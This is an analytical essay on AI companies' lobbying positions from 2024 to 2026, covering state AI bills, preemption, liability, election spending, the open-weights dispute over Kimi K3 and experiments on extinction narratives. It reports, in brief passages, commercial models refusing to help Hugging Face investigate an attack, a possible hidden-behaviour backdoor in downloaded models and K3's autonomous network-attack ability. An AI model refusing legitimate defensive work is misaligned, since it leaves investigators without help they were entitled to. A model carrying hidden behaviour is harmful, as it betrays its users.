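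In December 2025, after a second attempt in Congress had failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own, so the companies still needed Congress to preempt state laws. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was still pushing for preemption, while Anthropic's message was about safety and tighter regulation. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, lists Google, Meta and Microsoft among the other supporters of blanket preemption.

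The executives' public proposals became much stronger in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares essays that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis published within about five weeks. All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before the public could use them. Altman proposed a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries. Hassabis preferred a federally overseen, industry-funded standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews. Amodei went furthest and asked for a federal agency that would have the power to block a model's release from the day the agency opened.

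Anthropic's draft bill was considerably milder. Politico published it on 16 October 2026, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Organisations that evaluate models would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

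There are respectable reasons for such a draft. The president opposed regulation, so a milder bill had a better chance of becoming law. Anthropic may also have feared giving officials too much discretion, since the administration had intervened that summer to restrict or delay access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But Amodei had proposed letting an agency block a release immediately, which it cannot do if it has to prove imminent catastrophe in court. Anthropic had also asked California to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred, while Trump was out of office. The company seems to have long preferred punishing developers after a disaster to letting the government stop them beforehand, and Amodei's public proposal didn't reflect that.

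The voluntary agreement that Trump signed in late September 2026, sometimes called the Super Intelligence accord, required even less. It left OpenAI and Anthropic free to keep developing and selling models while Congress argued, but it did not include the binding rules they had asked for.

Calls for voluntary action also come from people who want AI companies bound by law. On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development, saying that the technology was probably moving faster than governments could (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the arrangement and did not see it as a replacement for legislation. Trump's agreement does not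 meet the verification condition, because it largely leaves companies to police themselves.

### Laws about chatbots, copyright and liability

Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, were among the first AI products to attract laws about present harm. In October 2025, Newsom signed California's SB 243, which requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured people sue. OpenAI praised the law after he signed it. The same day, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept such chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause certain other injuries. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, had campaigned against AB 1064.

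Trade groups make it harder to know what a company wants. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade groups generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts said that large companies may have more control over the groups' decisions than small ones. A trade group can therefore try to defeat a bill while a company that helps fund the group says nothing, or even welcomes the bill afterwards.

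OpenAI has since become more directly involved in rules for children. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that had backed AB 1064, planned a California ballot measure with similar limits. OpenAI proposed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two organisations agreed on a joint one. This gave OpenAI a say in rules it might otherwise have had to accept as written. OpenAI was also publicly supporting restrictions on ChatGPT, which it would have had little reason to do if it were interested only in distant dangers.

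OpenAI has defended itself more aggressively in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It blamed, among other things, his "misuse" of the product, since its terms did not allow him to use it without a parent's consent or to ask about self-harm. A defendant's lawyers usually raise every available defence, so the document is weak evidence of what executives believe. But it contrasts sharply with how readily they accept that developers would be responsible for catastrophes.

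Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They said the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI, which also faced more than a dozen private lawsuits, replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

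This offer is in tension with OpenAI's campaign to stop states from writing their own AI laws. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because some plans for preemption, including the one in Trump's executive order, leave room for state laws that protect children. The courts also haven't decided whether the allegations are true. Still, the lawsuits rely mainly on existing consumer protection and product liability law, which is harder for OpenAI to get changed than a new bill.

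OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about liability for catastrophic harm. Wired's *OpenAI Backs Bill That Would Limit Liability for AI-Enabled Mass Deaths or Financial Disasters* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect a developer from lawsuits over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, while OpenAI supported it and so sought less liability for the kind of event that Altman had warned about.

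Anthropic and OpenAI are closer on copyright, where money is immediately at stake. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that American companies would lose the AI race to China without the legal freedom to train on copyrighted work. Google made a similar request in milder terms. Anthropic argued in court that training on books was fair use, which American law permits without payment. The judge agreed that training was fair use but ruled that keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

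Elon Musk's company xAI distinguished the most severe risks from other harms more openly than any of its rivals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which deals with the most severe risks. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the code would damage innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

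### Does support fall as a bill comes closer to current products?

| Measure | Public warning or promise | Position on the measure | What the measure would restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Altman asks the US Senate for licences | OpenAI wants its general-purpose models kept out of the high-risk category | Models already on sale |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had called extinction from AI a global priority | OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose; Anthropic seeks changes, then gives cautious support; Musk supports | Mostly future models |
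| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks | Anthropic endorses; OpenAI asks for other agreements to count as compliance | Secrecy about safety practices |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | As for SB 53 | Anthropic calls it too broad; both companies welcome the revised version | Secrecy about safety practices |
| Federal preemption, 2025–26 | Executives ask for national rules | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft support; Anthropic opposes the ten-year ban on state laws | State governments |
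| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Amodei wants an agency that can block releases immediately | Draft requires proof of imminent catastrophe in court | Dangerous future models |
| Companion chatbot laws, California, 2025–26 | OpenAI promises protections for teenagers | OpenAI praises the milder law and negotiates a ballot measure; TechNet fights the stricter bill | Products already in use |
| Copyright, 2025 | None comparable | OpenAI and Google ask for freedom to train; Anthropic defends itself in court | Training of current and future models |
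| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | OpenAI says the most severe risks deserve the most attention | OpenAI supports protection from lawsuits; Anthropic opposes it | Victims' ability to sue |

Some of these positions fit the idea that companies object more to laws that affect what they already sell, but the most important ones do not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which was mostly about models that did not exist yet, while OpenAI praised SB 243, which affected products that millions of people were using.

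Companies' positions track the strength of a measure more closely than whether it addresses future catastrophes or present harm. They tend to accept laws that require them to publish information, test their models or adopt procedures they already have. They resist measures that would let a government stop a release, let victims collect large damages or take away material they train on. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites Anthropic's 2023 reassurance to customers that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "not alter current uses of Claude" as a sign that such policies may change little about a company's existing business.

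The pattern makes the companies' general calls for regulation less informative, though it doesn't prove that they are insincere, since almost any organisation prefers light rules to burdensome ones. Someone who hears that a company "supports regulation" would learn more by asking whether it supports a rule that could delay its next model.

Anthropic accepts more regulation than its competitors. It endorsed SB 53 when OpenAI didn't, gave SB 1047 cautious support, and opposed both the ten-year ban on state laws and the Illinois liability bill. These differences are hard to explain if the warnings are only a strategy that all the companies share. Anthropic may worry more about AI's risks than its competitors do, or it may have built its reputation on appearing more worried.

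### Are the companies objecting to bad drafting?

The companies say they oppose badly written bills and conflicting state rules, not regulation itself. The amendments they requested are a way to check this. If the claim is true, they should have asked for clearer definitions or a single set of duties rather than fewer duties, lower penalties or weaker enforcement.

OpenAI's letter about SB 53 partly supports the companies' explanation. If California had accepted the European code in place of its own paperwork, companies would have avoided doing the same work twice, and the code's safety chapter is demanding. Accepting a federal safety agreement would have been more generous to them, because those agreements were voluntary and a company could negotiate its own terms.

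The history of the RAISE Act gives some support to the companies' objection to conflicting rules. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the act after Hochul brought it into line with California's law. But she also reduced the fines, so it is impossible to tell which change persuaded them. Clark's worry about smaller companies was a poor example of a drafting objection, because the bill was aimed at the largest developers.

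Other requests were plainly about substance. OpenAI asked European lawmakers to remove an amendment that could have put its products in a stricter category, and Anthropic wanted California to give up most of its power to act before a disaster. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should hold companies responsible for results and let them choose their own methods. That is a reasonable way to regulate many products, but it doesn't fit existential risk well, because nobody would be left to hold a company responsible after human extinction.

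OpenAI's preference for federal rules is also less convincing because it has not always asked for binding ones. In 2024 it told California to leave the matter to the federal government. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government override state laws and offer companies a voluntary partnership instead. For at least a year, OpenAI used the prospect of national regulation to oppose state laws while asking for little of it. Its position had become tougher by 2026, when Altman was calling for international certification and the company's chief scientist for binding rules.

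### Election spending

The dispute over state AI laws has become a contest between political committees. Leading the Future, which supporters of the AI industry launched in August 2025, assembled more than $100 million to back sympathetic candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. Its funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The committee wants a single national policy instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

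Anthropic funded the other side in February 2026, when it gave $20 million to Public First Action. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, had founded the group to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own committees, which concentrate on state elections.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors donated more than $180 million before the midterms. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, argues that so much spending by so few people drowns out ordinary voters, whichever candidates it supports. It compares the donors to the cryptocurrency industry, which had recently spent heavily on elections to resist regulation.

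That comparison suits Leading the Future better than Public First Action. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He was exaggerating, since Anthropic's $20 million was not on that side, but the opponents of state laws have several times as much money. The donations also show a division in OpenAI's public position. Altman was asking for outside tests and certification while the company's president was helping to pay for a campaign against the legislator who wrote one of the few laws that require developers to explain how they test their models.

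Political money can influence legislators before anyone spends it. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Bores's colleagues in other states would have understood the message too. This kind of influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

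### Has anyone measured the effect on policy?

Wei and colleagues interviewed their 17 experts for 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

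Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, ordinary advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in nine. Agenda-setting is closest to the critics' complaint, because it includes persuading officials that some harms matter more than others. One AI ethics researcher said that the attention to text and image generation let police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. But the experts more often described companies talking about the race with China, or about safety as an obstacle to innovation, than about extinction. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening.

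These results show what well-informed people believed in early 2024, before most of the laws in the table existed. They don't show how much lobbying changed any law. Giving the experts a ready-made list may also have led them to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of influence, from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against whistleblowers, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Members of a private research forum had collected 25 of the articles. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two people read each article and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and companies' evasion of existing laws.

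The numbers depend heavily on which articles the team chose and who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. Before discussion, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. The team acknowledges that it cannot tell from its results whether any of these activities changed a regulation, and news reports are poor evidence of private lobbying.

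Even so, none of the 11 groups of arguments for weaker regulation that the study identified is about extinction or catastrophe. The complaint about inconsistent rules appeared in 7% of the articles, fewer than half as many as the claim that regulation stifles innovation. If talk of extinction helps companies avoid regulation, it doesn't do so through the arguments that reporters hear most often.

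Yew and Judge suggest a less direct route, through safety research. Companies make voluntary commitments look sufficient by describing their tests as rigorous enough to detect a dangerous model, but they also call the science of testing "nascent", which makes detailed laws look premature. Governments and universities then help develop the tests, which gives the voluntary system more authority. OpenAI used the word "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. Amodei also used it in his 2024 response to SB 1047, where he called the early stage of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

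Their argument explains how a sincere interest in safety could delay regulation, but Amodei doesn't fit it neatly. In the same response, he saw benefits in pushing companies to develop the science, and Anthropic eventually gave the bill cautious support. Testing was immature in 2024, and a law that prescribed particular tests might soon have become outdated. Yew and Judge analyse companies' documents and do not estimate how much any law changed. They also accept that the techniques may protect people even when they help a company avoid stricter rules.

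Comparing a company's requests with successive drafts of a bill gives better evidence of whether its lobbying had an effect. California's legislature removed parts of SB 1047 after Anthropic had objected to them, and Wiener acknowledged the company's influence on the changes. The European amendment that OpenAI disliked was also dropped, but Google and Microsoft had been lobbying for similar changes, and lawmakers had doubts of their own. In California, Anthropic got much of what it asked for, but OpenAI and Google still opposed the bill, and the governor then vetoed it. One reason he gave was the bill's focus on the largest models, which spared smaller companies.

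## Do the warnings point at rivals?

The easiest test of the accusation that AI companies shift blame onto rivals is July 2026, when most large American developers took a public position on a competitor's product. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and let anyone download the model from 27 July. K3 scored close to the best American models on many benchmarks and cost much less. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives its price as $15 per million output tokens (the small units of text a model writes), against $50 for Anthropic's Fable.

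Some American officials wanted to keep such models out. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on a trade blacklist, and K3 revived the idea. The administration also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation.

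### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to restrict open-weights models. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed over the weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number of signatories at 235 on 2 August, and a later August version of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 273 names.

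The letter never mentions China or Kimi. It argues that open-weights models make AI cheaper, increase competition and save customers from depending on one supplier. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it says that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". It also defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

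Amodei published a reply for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good if they lacked dangerous capabilities. He mainly feared that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He thought it did not matter whether those governments released their models, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army.

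His secondary fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would misbehave. He thought open-weights models might be riskier in this respect, wherever they came from, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and said this had never been his goal.

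Amodei asked for three other measures:

- an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with action against smuggling
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he said let Chinese developers get within a few months of American ones despite having fewer chips
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed

The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. If Anthropic sought restrictions only on particular models, that would not contradict his statement that it opposes banning the whole category. An unnamed source also told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies "or their allies" suggested to the administration that it ban open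 models, but that wording doesn't establish that Anthropic itself ever did so.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) goes further and describes Anthropic's position on distillation as an indirect way of eliminating its main open competitors. Amodei asked only for "policy interventions to deter this behavior", without saying which. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already threatened sanctions and blacklisting for distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If the government had followed Amodei's advice by imposing those penalties, American businesses could have lost access to Kimi K3 even without a ban on open weights.

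### What does each side sell?

The signatories had commercial reasons too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and in March it had announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weights AI, according to the Chinese business article *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026). Microsoft and Google rent out the computers that run open models. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that can't afford to train large models themselves. DoorDash, which signed later, uses an earlier Kimi model for simpler tasks.

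吕 interpreted OpenAI's absence from the first list as a defence of its business, which depends on charging for closed models. OpenAI signed within two days, perhaps for equally commercial reasons. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* says the administration backed off for the moment after the industry objected. OpenAI had its own reasons to discourage officials from deciding which models companies could offer. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that OpenAI had needed to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. She thinks some of the concern on both sides is probably genuine, but that everyone who commented on the ban had a business interest in preventing it.

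That is harder to believe of Anthropic, which had more to gain from a ban than almost anyone. It sold expensive closed models, and the government was accusing a cheaper competitor of copying one of them. Amodei's argument that a ban on American use would be useless went against his company's immediate interest, though he might also have thought the ban was unpopular and unlikely.

| Party | Danger it emphasised in July 2026 | Place on the grid | What it sells |
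|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Authoritarian governments overtake the US | Future; rival-held | Closed models |
| Anthropic | Misuse or misbehaviour of any powerful model | Future; own-product and rival-held | Closed models |
| Nvidia | Closed models fail unseen and concentrate power | Present and future; mostly rival-held | Chips; it also develops open models |
| Microsoft and Google | As for Nvidia | Present and future; own-product and rival-held | Cloud computing, and access to both open and closed models |
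| OpenAI | As for Nvidia | Present and future; own-product and rival-held | Mainly closed models |

Nvidia rarely warns of extinction, yet its letter emphasises the dangers of products that compete with open models. Companies without a dual role can evidently warn about rivals' products too. The letter's words also describe OpenAI's and Google's own best-selling models, although neither company seems to have drawn attention to that.

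### Earlier warnings about DeepSeek, Google and ChatGPT

OpenAI had been much more hostile to Chinese models a year earlier. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan (Lehane, 2025). In them, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required it to hand over user data on demand.

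The warning about user data applies to people who use DeepSeek's own app or website. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own computer doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything. Manipulation is a more serious worry for downloaded models, because a developer could in principle train hidden behaviour into them. But Lehane said only that China might do this.

The remedies he proposed were stricter for risks from OpenAI's rivals than for risks from its own products. Possible security requirements for data centres in allied countries included a ban on Chinese equipment and models that violated privacy or created security risks. American developers would share information about their own models only on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and would get relief from state laws in return.

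AI founders have also warned about one another. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control a planned for-profit company, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He wrote that Musk feared Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and that he and Brockman shared this fear. He added that the arrangement Musk wanted would let Musk become the dictator. He also questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive.

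The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever was not writing it to promote anything, so it is good evidence that the fear was real. It also shows how easily a sincere fear of AI becomes a fear of someone else having it. Altman had reasoned the same way about Google in 2015.

The quarrel later turned to present harm, which Musk was willing to discuss when the injured users were a competitor's customers. In January 2026, he responded to a post linking ChatGPT to several deaths by telling his followers on X not to let their loved ones use the chatbot. Altman replied by citing deaths in crashes involving Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's car company Tesla. He also criticised decisions about Grok, which regulators were then investigating for producing sexualised images of real people.

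### Can a safety rule shut competitors out?

Economists have a theory of how a company can profit from rules that cost it money, if those rules also raise its rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors close. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first. It can benefit even if they stay in business, because they produce less and it can then raise its price or take some of their customers. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

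Their model has one dominant firm and many small competitors. Suppose that a rule raises the dominant firm's average cost per unit by A, and the competitors' cost of producing one more unit by M. The dominant firm gains if

M ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f)] > A

where s is the dominant firm's market share, e measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and f measures how strongly the competitors' output responds to the price. The left-hand side is the amount by which the price can rise without the dominant firm selling less. If it has half the market and e and f both equal 1, the competitors' costs must rise by more than three times as much as its own.

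A safety rule may not work like this, because much of its cost would stay the same however many customers a company had. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed yearly cost doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it helps a large company mainly by driving small ones out of business or discouraging new ones from starting. Salop and Scheffman also considered both of these effects.

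If testing, audits and reports cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a firm with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while one with $50 million would probably have to close or find a rich investor. Exempting firms with less than $500 million in revenue would remove the smaller firm's reason to complain and give the larger firm one, because only the larger firm would have to pay.

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue if everyone pays | Share if firms under $500 million are exempt |
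|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 million | 40% | Nothing |

The exemption completely protects the start-up. The firm with $600 million still pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant, and it might be a more serious competitor than the start-up. A cost of 3.3% of revenue is unlikely to ruin the firm, but it could matter if the firm makes little profit. Whether safety rules shut out competitors therefore depends on their thresholds.

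Anthropic's own proposal has such thresholds. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) suggested in June that testing and reporting duties should apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED wrote that a handful of promising startups might, since competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars.

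Anthropic's framework might have exempted Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* (Curry, 2026) puts the company's annual recurring revenue at about $300 million in July, so the framework would have covered it only if it was spending more than $1 billion a year on research. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not design the thresholds to shut out its cheapest serious competitor. It also shows a weakness in the framework as a safety measure, because a company can build a dangerous model before it reaches the financial thresholds. Amodei's July request for tests of every sufficiently capable model would close that gap, and Anthropic suggests in the framework moving to a capability-based threshold later.

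The framework could still affect open-weights developers more than others. In extreme cases, it would let a government agency require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic could do that by switching off its servers, but a company that had published its weights could not recall the copies. Open-weights developers large enough to be covered by the framework would therefore have to be much surer that a model is safe before releasing it. That burden may be justified, and it would fall on Meta or Nvidia as much as on a Chinese company.

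In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that testing above a threshold, with smaller developers exempt, is the right structure. It adds that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

### Are open-weights models a different kind of danger?

A warning about a rival may be correct. Nobody can take back model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and both Anthropic and the letter's signatories accept this. The two sides disagree about how much it matters when the open models are weaker than the closed ones.

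In July the closed models were better at hacking than open-weights ones. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined K3 shortly after its release, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a long attack on a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best earlier open-weights model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, had reached step 11 and leading American models averaged 28.5. Four publicly available closed models had completed the whole attack in earlier tests. The institutes still judged that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies without further human help once somebody had directed it and given it initial access.

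K3 was therefore less capable than its American competitors but harder to control. Its developer can't block users who run the weights privately or detect their attacks. The capability gap may also close. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the British institute had found open models catching up with closed ones in cyber capabilities that year. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the measurements come from a government body that sells no models.

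The best evidence for the letter's claim that open models help defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's closed models carried out the attack after the company had reduced their safeguards for a test. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse the attacker's code because the requests looked like hacking. Hugging Face instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. A company that let trusted security teams use a less restricted closed model could have offered the same help, so the case shows a fault in the closed models' safeguards as much as an advantage of open weights.

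Biology may be different, because an attack could be much faster than the defence. Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model might help somebody use easily available materials to turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Giving the model to more honest people would not solve that problem quickly. No open model had helped anyone make such a weapon, but waiting for proof would be a poor policy because nobody could withdraw an open model after its release.

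The danger of irreversible release is thus a good reason to treat open models differently, but not to treat Chinese ones differently from American ones, as Amodei himself says. His case against China rests on what its government might do with powerful AI. Mishcon de Reya considers this a matter of American policy and "not a safety argument", since Anthropic sells models to the US government and for defence. That criticism is too narrow if safety includes protection from repression. Amodei also has some of the same fear about his own country. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he worries neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with sufficiently capable AI, and that he wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

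The accusation that Moonshot copied Fable has weaker support. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models, and China's commerce ministry called the American accusations a double standard, in CSET's translation. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only five weeks before K3 came out. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Moonshot could still have learned from older American models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had been worried enough about Chinese distillation to start sharing information on it by April.

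### Does each company accept the same rules for itself?

OpenAI's position became more even-handed between 2025 and 2026. In July its spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The outside tests Altman requested that summer would also have covered OpenAI's own models. If the report of private lobbying against Chinese models is accurate, the company had not entirely given up its earlier approach.

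The open-weights letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions, but it doesn't call for compulsory tests of anyone's models. A government can wait for evidence that a closed model is harmful and then order the developer to withdraw it. The signatories had just explained why this wouldn't work for an open model. Some of them may support testing separately, as Google's Hassabis does, but the letter doesn't solve this problem.

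Anthropic accepts compulsory tests for itself. Amodei wants them to work like aircraft safety checks, with the government able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's June framework also lists ways to limit that power, such as requiring the agency to go to court before acting. Amodei's other two requests cost the company little, because it doesn't sell chips to China and a crackdown on distillation would protect its own products. Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint about distillation hard to understand from an industry that has been sued for training on pirated books. Anthropic itself took authors' work without permission before objecting to others taking its models' outputs.

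Anthropic had also objected when the government restricted Anthropic's own models. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, officials ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Enforcing this by nationality was impractical, so Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. It called the order disproportionate and said the capability that worried officials was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web pointed out that supporters of open weights use the same argument, since restricting one capable model takes it away only from people who obey the rules.

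The two cases differ, as The Next Web acknowledges. Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model that it could monitor and withdraw, whereas Moonshot was about to give up that control permanently. The June order also singled out two models rather than setting a test that every developer had to pass, so Anthropic could oppose it and still want regulation without contradicting itself. But the argument that other models can already do the same thing would excuse almost any release by a company that isn't in the lead, including Moonshot's.

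## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction expect them to make people worry less about bias, fraud and other present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people and found no consistent sign that the warnings reduced concern about present harms.

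### The Zurich experiments

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate dangers such as biased decisions, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

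Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, in February 2024, the researchers asked 3,000 Americans whether AI was capable of causing each of them. They realised that this question mixed up a danger's likelihood with its impact, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about the two separately. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans about capability, likelihood and impact.

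| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
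| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had done nothing. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many makes flukes more likely.

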